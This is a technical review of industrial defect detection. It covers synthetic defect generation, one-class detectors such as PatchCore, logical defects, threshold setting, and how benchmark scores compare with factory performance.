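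The figure of 20 to 50 faulty parts is a rough guide, because the simulation is simpler than a factory. Every measurement in it is useful, whereas most pixels in a photograph have nothing to do with the defect. The test faults come from the same ring as the training faults, so the classifier is never tested on a completely different kind of fault, such as one a new supplier might introduce. Good parts also probably matter more when the data are images. Krassnig and Gruber say that tens of thousands of good image patches taught their classifier which variations in a printed foil are acceptable, and so kept false rejects low.

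### Making defects to order

The direct way to get more defects is to damage good parts on purpose. This wastes parts, and Wheat and colleagues warn that some natural defects are hard to reproduce. Artificial defects can still be useful for training, but they don't fully replace real data if they differ from the defects the process produces.

Adding artificial defects to images of good parts is cheaper. In their review, Krassnig and Gruber describe programs that cut a patch out of a good image, rotate or resize it, and paste it somewhere else. Another program, DRAEM, uses Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, to draw an irregular blob, then fills it with texture from an unrelated picture. Krassnig and Gruber's own generator draws a line that wanders at random and gives it a random texture. None of these methods requires a photograph of a real defect, but the results often lack realism and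 variety.

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can produce more convincing defects, but many need real examples to learn from, and they are slow because they generate every image from scratch. For the Philips shavers, Sapoutzoglou and colleagues used one that generates the whole picture and the isolated defect at the same time, which also shows where the defect is. They trained a classifier to tell three print defects apart, using 10 to 15 real images per defect and generated images for the rest. As the total rose from 50 to 500 images per defect, accuracy on 24 real test images rose from 67% to 83%.

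That is a gain of four images. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they did not train a classifier on the real images alone for comparison. The classifier also only had to name the type of defect, as a separate detector distinguished defective shavers from good ones.

### FLASH: generate once, reuse many times

A newer approach uses vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text, to decide what a plausible defect would be. Das, Gangireddy and colleagues (2026), in *FLASH*, combine such a model with cheap cutting and pasting, so that they need only a few generated images per product. Their method has five stages:

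1. **Generate a defect.** A vision-language model looks at a picture of a good product and describes a plausible defect. An image generator then redraws the picture with that defect in it.
2. **Cut it out.** The generator may shift or recolour the whole picture, so software lines up the two versions and matches their colours. It then marks the pixels that differ by more than the surrounding noise and cuts out that region.
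3. **Check it.** The software tests whether the defect stands out from its background, and the vision-language model judges whether an inspector would count it as a defect. A person reviews those that the model turns down. Defects that pass go into a bank.
4. **Choose a place.** For each new picture of a good product, the software separates the object from the background and uses random noise to pick a spot on it.
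5. **Blend it in.** The software takes a defect from the bank, resizes and rotates it, matches its colour to the new surface and smooths the edges. It also records exactly which pixels it has changed.

The first three stages happen once per product and the last two once per image. Das and colleagues estimate that producing 90 images from three generated originals takes about 98 seconds, compared with 1,348 seconds for AnoStyler, which generates each defect separately. The estimate leaves out some of the preparation, including the checks by the vision-language model.

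Das and colleagues tested FLASH on eight products, including fabric, rice, sheet metal and glass vials. The detectors learned only from images of good products, and the artificial defects were used to set each detector's threshold. They measured the results by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged images that are defective). With a detector called SuperADD, FLASH reached an F1 of 78.1%, compared with 83.6% when real defects set the threshold. Those real defects came from the test set, so 83.6% is more of an upper limit than a score a factory could expect.

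Defects made with plain Perlin noise did slightly better than FLASH on the same detector, at 79.1%, but FLASH beat Perlin noise on the other four detectors by 7 to 17 percentage points.

With FLASH's thresholds, all five detectors also get the same F1 score on fabric (73.17%), rice (81.08%) and sheet metal (88.24%). Five different detectors are unlikely to tie like this unless they are all flagging every image, in which case F1 depends only on the mix of good and defective images in the test. On fruit jelly, three of the detectors score 85.71%, the F1 that flagging every image would give with 60 defective images and 20 good ones. If the detectors did flag every image, the 78.1% is weak evidence that FLASH sets useful thresholds, because a factory can't use a detector that rejects every good part.

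The scores for marking defective pixels are more informative because flagging everything earns a low score. SuperADD reached 38.4% with FLASH, 19.4% with Perlin noise and 51.5% with real defects. Variety helped some detectors. In a test on three of the products, increasing the number of generated originals from three to 14 raised the pixel score of a detector called Dinomaly from 32.8% to 43.6%, but raised SuperADD's by only about one point.

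### Adding a few real defects to many artificial ones

Krassnig and Gruber tested training a classifier on artificial defects first and adding real ones as a factory finds them. They began with up to 100,000 good image patches of printed foil and as many with artificial defects. During training, each patch had a 1 in 32 chance of being replaced by one with a real defect, so a batch of 128 contained four on average. The few real defects therefore appeared regularly in training without dominating it.

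They sorted the real defects into "point" defects, such as scratches and pinholes, and "area" defects, such as misaligned patterns and the strokes left by a printing blade. The table shows how many real defects the classifier missed under two kinds of lighting.

| Real defects added in training | Missed in dark-field images (of 95) | Missed in bright-field images (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 28 |
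| 9 or 10, point defects only | 17 | 25 |
| 9 or 10, area defects only | 15 | 6 |
| 9 or 10, both sorts | 15 | 5 |
| All available (172 and 146) | 4 | 2 |

In bright-field images, training on nine real defects of both sorts cut the misses from 28 to 5 and the false reject rate from 0.6% to 0.2%. Area defects made up 23 of the 28 original misses, and Krassnig and Gruber's program could not draw blade strokes at all. Nine real area defects supplied the missing examples and brought most of the improvement, while nine more point defects, a kind the classifier had already seen in artificial form, hardly helped.

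Artificial defects also helped. Krassnig and Gruber compared classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing. On the dark-field images, oversampling ten real defects gave 0.70, artificial defects alone gave 0.81, and the two together gave 0.91, the same as oversampling all 172 real defects. The advantage can disappear when there are plenty of real defects. On the bright-field images, oversampling about 36 or more real defects gave over 0.98, slightly better than any of the mixtures of real and artificial defects.

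These results are probably somewhat optimistic because Krassnig and Gruber had too few defects for a separate validation set, so they also used the test images to choose the final model and its threshold. They made only one random selection of real defects, and a different nine might have given better or worse results. Still, the drop from 28 misses to 5 is large and has a clear cause. A factory with a few real photographs should probably add them to its artificial defects, starting with the kinds that its software draws badly.

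### Defects that nobody thought to make

The main objection to artificial defects is still that people can make only the ones they think of. The software couldn't draw the blade strokes, but that was a milder problem because the engineers knew about them and made up for the gap with a few photographs.

In FLASH, a vision-language model suggests the defects, and the software rejects any that do not fit the types listed for each product in a configuration file written in advance. The defects are therefore still limited by the imagination of whoever writes the file. A looser file would allow more surprising suggestions, though the model would probably still favour defects that people have already photographed or described.

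Krassnig and Gruber argue that the problem is smaller than it sounds, because engineers often know what can go wrong in a process before they have examples of it. In those cases, most new defects will fall within a range they can anticipate. Their argument is reasonable for a well-understood printing process. It applies less well to the Bolt, which General Motors recalled months before anyone had identified the cause of the fires.

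An artificial defect can be useful without looking like a real one, as long as it teaches the model where acceptable variation ends. Krassnig and Gruber's classifier, trained without any real defects, caught 73 of the 95 real defects in the dark-field images. These included most of the area defects, some of which have small features that resemble the artificial points. A classifier trained this way therefore has a fair chance of catching new defects that share something with the artificial ones, but perhaps not others.

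Open-set supervised detection trains a model on many good parts and a few examples of some kinds of defect, aiming for it to give high anomaly scores to other kinds as well. Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, call the known kinds "gray swans" and the unknown ones "black swans". They found that, on images of tiles, an ordinary supervised detector trained with ten known defects was worse at telling unfamiliar defects from good tiles than one trained only on good tiles.

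Ding and colleagues' own model has four parts that share the same image features. The first learns from the known defects. The second learns from artificial ones, made by cutting a rectangle from a good image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere. The third subtracts the average features of a few good reference images and detects anything unusual in what is left, which can reveal a defect that resembles none of the examples. The fourth learns what good images have in common. The anomaly score is the sum of the first three outputs minus the fourth. Ding and colleagues report that this model outperformed five others across nine datasets, five of them from industrial inspection.

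Later results on 3D scans are less encouraging. For *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned washers, screws, nuts and other machined parts that had real dents, bumps, scratches and deformations from production lines. Their detector stores one collection of features from good parts and another from known and simulated defects. A part gets a high anomaly score if its features are far from the good collection, and a higher one if they are also close to the defective collection.

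With five known defects per class, Liang and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 84.4%, compared with at most 67.1% for versions of Ding and colleagues' model adapted to 3D scans. But a version of Liang and colleagues' detector that learned only from good parts reached 83.1%, so the defects added just 1.3 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from removing stored defect features that were too similar to good ones. Before that step, the known and simulated defects together had added 0.1 points. With ten known defects per class, AUROC fell to 82.7%, although the detector located the damage more accurately.

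Open-set training therefore only partly answers the objection. It can use known defects and still detect others, but in these scans most of its ability to detect an unfamiliar defect came from the good parts. On the imaginary line, a classifier trained on 20 severe defects would work best alongside a detector trained only on good parts, with either one able to hold a part for a closer look.

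## Detecting unfamiliar defects by learning only from good parts

One-class methods can catch types of defect that nobody has recorded, because they model how much good parts vary rather than what defects look like. Training examples are plentiful, since the hypothetical production line makes nearly 50,000 good parts for every severe defect.

Many papers call such detectors "unsupervised". Baitieva and colleagues prefer "one-class", because somebody still has to label the training parts as good, and a truly unsupervised method uses no labels.

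### PatchCore step by step

A standard one-class method is PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It compares small patches of a photograph with patches from photographs of good parts:

1. A neural network that has already learned to classify everyday photographs processes each picture of a good part. For every patch, it produces a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what the patch looks like.
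2. PatchCore collects the vectors from all the pictures in a memory bank, then discards most of them.
3. When a new part arrives, the same network turns its picture into vectors. PatchCore measures the distance from each one to the nearest vector in the bank.
4. The largest of those distances becomes the anomaly score of the whole image.

Roth and colleagues take the vectors from the middle layers of the network because the last layers have lost much of the fine detail and are specialised for telling everyday objects apart, which has little to do with inspecting parts.

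*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) gives typical sizes. Its version divides each picture into a 28 by 28 grid of 784 patches and describes each patch with a vector of 1,536 numbers. Sixty pictures of good toothbrushes produce 47,040 vectors, of which it keeps 1%, or 470.

PatchCore chooses which vectors to keep by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. A random selection would consist mostly of common patches and could leave out rare but acceptable ones, which the detector would then flag. Roth and colleagues got an AUROC of 99.0% on the MVTec images with 1% of the vectors and 99.1% with all of them.

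Suppose, for example, that each patch has only two features, and the good parts supply six patches: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (6, 5), (6, 6) and (9, 2). The memory bank has room for three. If the first stored patch is (1, 1), the second is (9, 2), which is farthest from it at a distance of 8.1. The third is (6, 6), which is 5 away from the nearer of the two stored patches. The bank is now full, and each discarded patch is 1 away from its nearest stored patch.

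A new part then arrives with these three patches:

| New patch | Nearest stored patch | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | √(1² + 0²) = 1 |
| (6, 7) | (6, 6) | √(0² + 1²) = 1 |
| (2, 9) | (6, 6) | √(4² + 3²) = 5 |

The image score of 5 is above the threshold of 2, so the system rejects the part, even though no earlier part had a patch like (2, 9).

Using the largest distance keeps hundreds of normal patches from masking a small defect. If 783 patches had a distance of 1 and one had a distance of 5, the average would be only 1.005. The full method also multiplies the largest distance by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is higher if the nearest stored patch is unlike its own neighbours, and so was rare even among good parts.

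Ordinary distance ignores that some features usually rise and fall together. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) corrects for this by using the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9 in good patches. If both features are one standard deviation higher in a new patch than in a stored one, the ordinary distance is 1.4 and the Mahalanobis distance is 1.0. If one feature is one standard deviation higher and the other is one lower, the ordinary distance is still 1.4, but the Mahalanobis distance is 4.5 because good patches rarely vary that way.

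On three sets of pharmaceutical images, Ferrari and colleagues' method raised the average AUROC from 98.1% to 98.6%. The method also builds its memory bank differently, so the correction may not account for the whole gain. The correction might help most with defects that combine ordinary features in an unusual way within a single patch.

### Imitation, likelihood and reconstruction

A teacher-student detector replaces the memory bank with a second network. The teacher is a pretrained network that stays fixed, and the student learns to reproduce its output on pictures of good parts. The student has never practised on defects, so its output there should differ from the teacher's:

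score at a point = average over features of (teacher's output − student's output)²

*Uninformed Students* (2019), an early version, trains several students and also treats disagreement among them as a sign of a defect.

The weakness of this approach is that the student may learn to imitate the teacher on defects too. *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2022) attributes this to giving both networks the same design. Batzner, Heckler and König (2023) noticed while developing *EfficientAD* that training on more images of good parts can make the problem worse. They kept the same design for both networks but trained the student only on the features it currently reproduced worst. They also penalised it for producing any output on unrelated everyday photographs.

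A normalising flow estimates how likely a part's features are. It learns a reversible function, f, that maps the features of good parts onto a bell curve. The score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

score = −ln p(x) = −ln q(f(x)) − ln |det J(x)|

Here q is the height of the bell curve, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. With one feature and no stretching, a value one standard deviation from the average scores 1.4, and a value four standard deviations away scores 8.9.

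Flows can be poor at showing where a defect is, which matters if a person has to check the part. When Baitieva and colleagues tested detectors on photographs of pills, a flow called CSFlow had nearly the same AUROC as PatchCore (91.2% against 93.2%). But it scored 29.6%, against PatchCore's 92.7%, on a measure of how well the detector marked the defective areas.

Reconstruction methods compress a picture and rebuild it. A model that has learned to rebuild only good parts should leave the defect out, so the difference reveals it:

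score at a pixel = (original − reconstruction)²

But the model may also reproduce the defect. If a good surface has a brightness of 200 and a crack has 80, a reconstruction without the crack differs from the original by 120 where the crack is, while one that shows the crack at 90 differs by only 10. False rejects are also common, because reconstructions tend to blur the fine detail on good parts.

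Chen, Moradi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Flow Mismatching*. Their model learns to turn random noise gradually into pictures of good parts. To test a new picture, they follow a straight path from noise to that picture and check, at several points, whether the model would move each pixel the same way:

mismatch at a pixel = t² × (model's velocity − (y − x₀))²

The pixel moves from x₀ in the noise to y in the picture as t goes from 0 to 1. Suppose x₀ is 0.2 and y is 0.9, but the model predicts 0.5 for a good part. Halfway along, the pixel is at 0.55. It needs a velocity of 0.7 to match the picture, but the model's velocity is −0.1. The two differ by 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.25 × 0.8², or 0.16. If the picture had 0.5 at that pixel, the velocities would agree and the mismatch would be zero.

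Chen and colleagues combine the results from several random starts and times. The image score is the highest pixel value plus the average of the top 1% of pixels.

The mismatch is never zero, even for real pictures of good parts, because a noisy picture does not fully determine the clean one. Chen and colleagues prove that the average mismatch is this uncertainty plus a term that measures how far a picture departs from good parts. A defect that adds little to the second term can therefore be hard to detect.

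### Unusual parts and harmful parts

None of these scores measures severity. In the two-feature example, the patch at (2, 9) might be a harmless smear of grease, while a dangerous hairline crack might produce a patch at (2, 2). The crack's patch is 1.4 away from the nearest stored patch, so the system passes the crack and rejects the smear. Lowering the threshold would help only if good parts reliably scored below 1.4.

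In *Are Anomaly Scores Telling the Whole Story?*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested how well anomaly scores reflect the severity of defects. They sorted the defects in two public image collections into three levels, from easily repaired to severe, with good parts as level zero. They compared parts from different levels and counted how often the part from the more severe level had the higher score. The best detectors got more than 80% of the comparisons right.

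That result overstates how well defects are ranked by severity, because many of the comparisons are between a good part and a defective one. If all four levels were the same size, half the comparisons would be of this kind, and a detector that got all of those right but ranked the defects at random would score 75%. The researchers also based the severity levels on their own judgements about types of defect, without cost data from a factory.

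Another approach is to grade severity separately. *MAOL* (2026) trains a model on defects labelled by severity and accounts for the order of the grades. This makes sense for common defects, but it needs labelled examples of severe ones, and the imaginary factory has hardly any.

### Logical defects have no abnormal patch

Suppose the patch at (9, 2) in the example is a screw. A part arrives without it, and the camera sees bare surface there instead, with features (1, 2). That patch is 1 away from a stored one. If the other patches are normal too, the part scores 1 and passes. PatchCore checks whether every new patch has a match in the memory bank, but it doesn't check whether every stored patch has a match in the new picture. (A missing screw that leaves an unfamiliar empty hole may still get a high score.)

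The same problem arises in 3D scans. *Beyond Geometry* (2026) notes that a missing component leaves no points to compare, and that a wrongly assembled product may consist entirely of normal parts.

Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) built the *VID-AD* dataset entirely from defects of this sort. In one of its ten scenes, a correct tray has two bolts on the left, two washers in the middle and two nuts on the right. The defective trays have missing, extra or misplaced pieces. PatchCore's average AUROC across all scenes was 44.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) got 50.3% when they ran PatchCore on the same dataset for *EviRef*.

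Detecting a logical defect means checking a rule about the whole product. *CASCADE* (2026) distinguishes rules that a system can check by counting or matching, such as one pushpin per compartment, from rules that need a measurement, such as a required cable length.

Huang and colleagues' method, EviRef, learns such rules from pictures of good products. It first labels each region of a picture as a known component, such as a bolt or a washer. It then checks three things against separate memories:

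- how much of the picture each component takes up
- whether the picture as a whole resembles the good ones in content
- where the components are in relation to each other and how their sizes compare

A tray with one bolt missing, for instance, has about half the usual area of bolt. For each check, EviRef calculates how far the result is from normal, in standard deviations, and adds the three together:

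score = sum over the three checks of (result − average for good pictures) ÷ standard deviation for good pictures

Its average AUROC was 92.1%, or 88.9% without an extra step that reads printed labels in one of the scenes. The second check is there because the software may label an unfamiliar component as the known component it most resembles, and the other two checks would then find nothing wrong. The results are encouraging, but each scene has only two rules, and an assembled product may have dozens.

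A check on the whole picture can't replace a check on patches because, as *LogiCo* (2026) notes, it struggles with subtle structural defects. EfficientAD therefore uses both. Alongside its teacher and student, it compresses the entire picture into 64 numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. The rebuilding usually fails if, say, there are two cables where there should be one. Even so, EfficientAD's AUROC on Nakata and colleagues' scenes was only 53.9%. Modelling the layout of components explicitly seems to work better. *SALAD* (2025) does so and reports an AUROC of 96.1% on MVTec LOCO, the standard benchmark for logical defects.

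### Shrinking and cropping the picture

Cropping can remove a defect from an image before the detector processes it. Roth and colleagues shrink each image to 256 by 256 pixels and keep the central 224 by 224, which removes 16 pixels from every side, or 23% of the area. If a part fills the frame, a chip on its edge may be cropped out. Baitieva and colleagues warn that cropping can also inflate test results by removing false alarms near the edges.

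Shrinking an image mostly affects thin defects. Reducing a picture from 2,048 pixels wide to 256 narrows a four-pixel-wide crack to half a pixel, and the crack blends into the surface around it. Larger images often help, but not with every detector. When Baitieva and colleagues increased the width and height from 256 to 512 pixels, PatchCore's average AUROC rose from 91.6% to 94.1%, while that of a teacher-student method called RD4AD fell from 90.7% to 82.5%.

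Another solution is to cut a large picture into overlapping tiles. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) do this in *SuperADD*, a descendant of PatchCore and one of the detectors that Das and colleagues tested with FLASH. SuperADD finds very small defects in rice and walnuts, but it often misses thin scratches on cans and sheet metal, or a single hair in fruit jelly. It also often misses broken-off pieces and empty vials, and tiles may not help with those because each tile shows the detector less of the object.

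### Defects hidden among the training parts

If a defective part gets into the training set, a one-class detector learns to treat the defect as normal. PatchCore is especially vulnerable because it fills its memory bank with the vectors farthest from the rest, and a defect's vector is likely to be among them. In the two-feature example, if (2, 9) were among the training patches, it would enter the bank before (6, 6). With room for four patches, the bank would hold both, and the defective part's score would fall from 5 to 1.

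An unscreened sample from the imaginary production line will occasionally include a severe defect. A correctly labelled photograph of that defect would be a rare and useful example for a classifier, but including it in a one-class training set makes the detector more likely to pass similar defective parts.

Average scores can hide the harm done by defective images in the training set. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4% of the good training images with defective ones, PatchCore's AUROC fell only from 89.2% to 87.3%. At 16%, it was still 84.7%. But if the defective images all show one kind of defect, the detector could start missing that kind while its average score barely changes.

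The same risk arises when people correct a detector after installation. In Abbas and colleagues' system, an inspector can mark a flagged part as good, and the software adds patches from the part's image to the memory bank. When the detector started with ten good pictures of each product, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the performance gap to a detector with the full training set. When the detector missed a defect, the software deleted the stored patches most similar to the defect, but this made almost no difference.

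Abbas and colleagues used the correct labels in place of a human inspector, so their simulated inspector made no mistakes. On a real line, an inspector who wrongly cleared a severe defect would add its patches to the bank, and the software's method for correcting misses would probably not fix this.

### Choosing a threshold without any defects

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) argues that an inspection system needs a threshold and estimates of the false reject rate and recall at that threshold, as well as a detector that ranks parts well. A factory can set the threshold and estimate the false reject rate using only good parts, but it cannot estimate recall that way.

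Abbas and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training images' scores, which flags about 10% of those images. At that rate, the imaginary line would reject nearly 100,000 good parts in a million, compared with 4,995 for the installed model. The rate for new parts could be even higher, because the memory bank came from the training images, so they score low against it.

Roming and colleagues avoid that bias by keeping one eighth of the good images out of the memory bank. They set the threshold by multiplying the 95th percentile of those images' scores by a fixed number between 1.3 and 1.5. This worked better than using a higher percentile, such as the 99th, but a factory with no examples of defects can't check whether the same multiplier suits its own parts. Even in the researchers' own tests, the threshold was too high to catch all of a scratch on sheet metal, though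 the detector gave the scratch high scores.

A factory that wants a false reject rate of 0.5% needs many good parts to set the threshold accurately, since only about one in 200 should score above it. A line that makes a million parts can easily supply them. The miss rate is harder to estimate, because the factory can't tell from the scores of good parts whether the detector would catch all 20 severe defects at that threshold or none of them.

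## How image-based detectors perform under factory conditions

Researchers developed most of the detectors in the previous section on MVTec AD, a 2019 collection of photographs of 15 products. According to *MIAD* (2022), it has 3,629 good images for training and a test set of 467 good and 1,258 defective images, with 73 types of defect. Detectors now score almost perfectly on it. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.0% for a single model that handles all 15 products, with 100% on several of them, and Baitieva and colleagues cite detectors that exceed 99.9%.

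Scores that high leave little room to measure differences between detectors. The average product has 84 defective test images and 31 good ones, which makes about 2,600 pairs of one defective and one good image. A detector with an AUROC of 99.9% ranks the good image as more likely to be defective in about three of those pairs. With only 31 good images, a single false reject is a 3% false-reject rate, so the test can't distinguish a detector that rejects 0.5% of good parts from one that rejects 2%.

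### MVTec AD 2

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder successor to MVTec AD, because the leading detectors often scored within one percentage point of each other on the original. The new dataset has more than 8,000 images in eight scenarios: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some of the objects are transparent or overlap, defect-free examples can vary widely, and some defects are extremely small. The detectors tested had average AU-PRO scores below 60%.

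AU-PRO, the area under the per-region overlap curve, measures how well a detector marks the defective areas in a picture. Per-region overlap is the share of each defective area that the detector marks, averaged over all the areas. The curve plots this average against the share of good pixels wrongly marked as the detection threshold changes. AU-PRO is the area under the curve up to a limit on the share of wrongly marked pixels, which Baitieva and colleagues set at 30%.

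Later results on MVTec AD 2 mostly use segmentation F1, which needs a single threshold:

segmentation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of pixels marked by the detector that are defective, and recall is the share of defective pixels that it marks. Both are calculated over all the pixels in a product's test set, so large defects influence them most.

Pixel-level F1 barely changes when a detector misses a small defect, even if that defect is the dangerous one. Suppose the test images contain a stain of 1,000 pixels and a crack of 10, and a detector marks 900 pixels of the stain, none of the crack and 100 good pixels. Its F1 is 89.6%, and marking the whole crack as well would raise that only to 90.1%. AU-PRO uses the share of each defect that the detector marks, averaged over the defects, and that average would rise from 45% to 95%.

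The two measures are therefore not comparable, and an F1 of 57% on these images is not a drop from an AU-PRO of 59%. Progress has to be judged on one measure at a time, so the table compares F1 scores on two test sets whose answers MVTec keeps on its own server. Both sets show the same scenes, one under the lighting used in training and the other under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting.

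| Detector | F1, usual lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow (a normalising flow) | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| ISVL (winner of a 2025 challenge) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% |

The first four rows are from Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues' report on the 2025 challenge, *From Benchmarks to Reality* (2025). The last row is from Roming and colleagues, whose SuperADD also reached 62.6% on a third test set with public answers.

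That is a large improvement in a short time, though some of it came from heavier computing. All the valid 2025 entries used large images, and most relied on strong pretrained networks. No team reported how long its detector took to check an image or how much memory it needed, so a factory can't tell from the scores whether the detector would keep up with a production line.

The averages also obscure failures on particular products. SuperADD's F1 score under the usual lighting was 88.5% on fabric but 26.4% on wall plugs and 11.6% on cans. Under mixed lighting, its average F1 fell by only three points, but its F1 on cans fell to 0.4%.

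SuperADD's F1 was 0.00% on the public images of cans, where the defects are barely visible to the human eye. This may be partly due to the threshold, which was chosen without any examples of defects. Roming and colleagues also calculated the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 5%, and got 51.6% for the same images. If they scaled that area in the usual way, guessing would give about 2.5%, so the anomaly scores seem to have carried some information about the defects that was lost when the threshold was applied.

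Roming and colleagues built SuperADD for the industrial track of VAND 4.0, a challenge that ran from April 1 to May 14, 2026. The rules required the same design and settings for all eight products, whereas successful entries in 2025 had often adjusted theirs to each one. This makes SuperADD's 57.4% more impressive, since a factory with many products can't tune a detector for each. But Roming and colleagues compare SuperADD with the 2025 entries and not with the other 2026 entries, some of which may have done better.

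Changes in how a camera takes its pictures can do more damage than the lighting in MVTec AD 2. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows, colour changes and shifts in perspective to test images from three datasets. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, and that of the teacher-student method RD4AD fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Real changes of background, lighting and camera angle were milder in their tests on aero-engine blades, where RD4AD lost less than four points. (Slow drift over months needs a different kind of test.)

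### How many good parts a detector can clear

A factory that already employs inspectors could use a detector to clear the obviously good parts and have people check the rest. Baitieva and colleagues, who work for the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, measure how useful this would be with PG2, or "presorted good at 2%". This is the industry measure mentioned in the first section:

PG2 = good parts passed ÷ all good parts, with the threshold set to miss 2% of defective parts

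The VAD dataset has 5,000 images of a single product, with more than 20 types of real defect. PatchCore had the highest AUROC on it of the eight one-class detectors compared, at 88.0%. But its PG2 was 16.5%, which means inspectors would still have to check 83.5% of the good parts, or about 834,000 in every million parts on the hypothetical production line.

The two figures can be so far apart because AUROC counts every pair of good and defective parts equally, while PG2 depends on the defective parts with the lowest scores. If 88 out of 100 defective parts score above every good part and the other 12 score below every good part, the AUROC is 88%. To miss only two defective parts, the factory has to set the threshold below the scores of ten of those 12, which flags every good part and makes PG2 zero.

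Choosing a detector by AUROC can therefore mean choosing the wrong one. On VAD, MSFlow had a lower AUROC than PatchCore (84.4%) but cleared 26.6% of the good parts. Improvements that look minor in AUROC can also be large in PG2. In the test of larger images described in the previous section, PatchCore's average AUROC rose by only 2.5 points, but its PG2 rose from 40.9% to 60.0%. A factory would then have to check about two-fifths of the good parts instead of three-fifths.

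Across the eight datasets in the main comparison, the highest PG2 was 82.8%, which CSFlow achieved on images of metal parts. Even this score may overstate its performance, because the dataset is one of those with only a few defective objects.

High scores on MVTec AD were a poor guide to performance under factory conditions. GLASS, one of the detectors that exceed 99.9% on MVTec AD, had an AUROC of 79.2% on VAD and cleared 10.3% of the good parts. Newer detectors often did worse than the older PatchCore and RD4AD. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the field has fitted its methods to MVTec AD, partly because researchers commonly check the test set during training and report the best result. In their own tests on VAD, stopping training early raised the score of a detector called SimpleNet from 68.4% after a fixed 160 rounds to 82.5% after about 12. They used separate validation images to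 decide when to stop, which is legitimate, but a researcher who used the test images instead could report a similar gain that might not carry over to a factory.

Training on defective parts hardly helped. VAD includes 1,000 defective training images, far more than most factories could collect. Trained on all of them, the open-set model by Ding and colleagues reached an AUROC of 88.6% and a PG2 of 21.3%, and DevNet, another supervised detector, reached 89.0% and 12.5%. PatchCore did about as well without training on any defects. In the simulation by Wheat and colleagues, supervised methods needed only about 50 faulty parts to outperform the alternatives, but that simulation used ten clean measurements, evidently a much easier problem than photographs of 20 kinds of defect. The choice of methods may also matter. Baitieva and colleagues tested only two supervised models, and they suggest that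 the artificial defects some such models add during training don't resemble the real ones.

### Shiny metal parts at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on US nuclear weapons, often makes the specialised parts it needs in small numbers. For *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 detectors on BowTie, a set of images of reflective metal parts, some with defects such as gouges, nicks and chips. After they left out one tray with inconsistent colour and magnification, 1,224 images remained, 94 of which showed defects. The trays fell into three groups, called colour profiles, that look different in the photographs.

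For each profile, the detectors were trained on about 300 good images, and the threshold was chosen using a validation set that included defective parts. Using defective parts favored the detectors, since a factory with no recorded defects couldn't choose a threshold this way.

Szklarzewski and colleagues scored the detectors by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for defective parts and good parts. Results varied most for CFlow, a normalising flow, which scored 0.863 on the first profile and 0.170 on the second. They also give the F1 for defective parts alone, and the test sets are so small that only one combination of missed defects and false alarms fits each pair of scores. The table shows the errors worked out from these scores for three of the detectors.

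| Detector | Profile 1 (17 defective, 38 good) | Profile 2 (10 defective, 39 good) | Profile 3 (21 defective, 37 good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 3 missed, 3 rejected | 0 missed, 10 rejected | 5 missed, 11 rejected |
| PatchCore | 3 missed, 6 rejected | 1 missed, 23 rejected | 3 missed, 7 rejected |
| CFlow | 5 missed, 1 rejected | 0 missed, 39 rejected | 3 missed, 13 rejected |

On a set with ten defective parts, CFlow scored a macro F1 of 0.170 because it rejected every part, so it caught all the defects but was useless. On a set with 17 defective parts, it scored 0.863, which Szklarzewski and colleagues call excellent, but it missed five of them (29%). Macro F1 doesn't show the miss rate because it treats missed defects and false rejects as much the same kind of mistake.

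Across the profiles, the best-scoring detector for each one missed a total of 6 of the 48 defective parts and rejected 20 of the 114 good ones. The samples are too small to estimate the rates precisely (on the second profile, one more miss would raise the miss rate by ten percentage points), but 6 misses in 48 is far more than a buyer would expect from the scores on MVTec AD.

No single adjustment fixed the problem. Converting the images to greyscale raised CFlow's score on the second profile by 0.558 but lowered it on the first by 0.440. Enlarging the images raised PatchCore's score on the second profile from 0.500 to 0.771 but lowered EfficientAD's score on the first. A factory would have to test such settings for each detector and each type of part, which requires defective examples it may not have.

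Szklarzewski and colleagues suspected a problem with the training images because so many different detectors struggled on the same data. They ran every detector on its own training images, which supposedly showed only good parts, and marked any image that six or more detectors flagged. The marked images were meant for expert review, not as proof that the parts were bad. After they removed these images and retrained the detectors, PatchCore's score on the second profile rose from 0.500 to 0.764 and CFlow's from 0.170 to 0.531.

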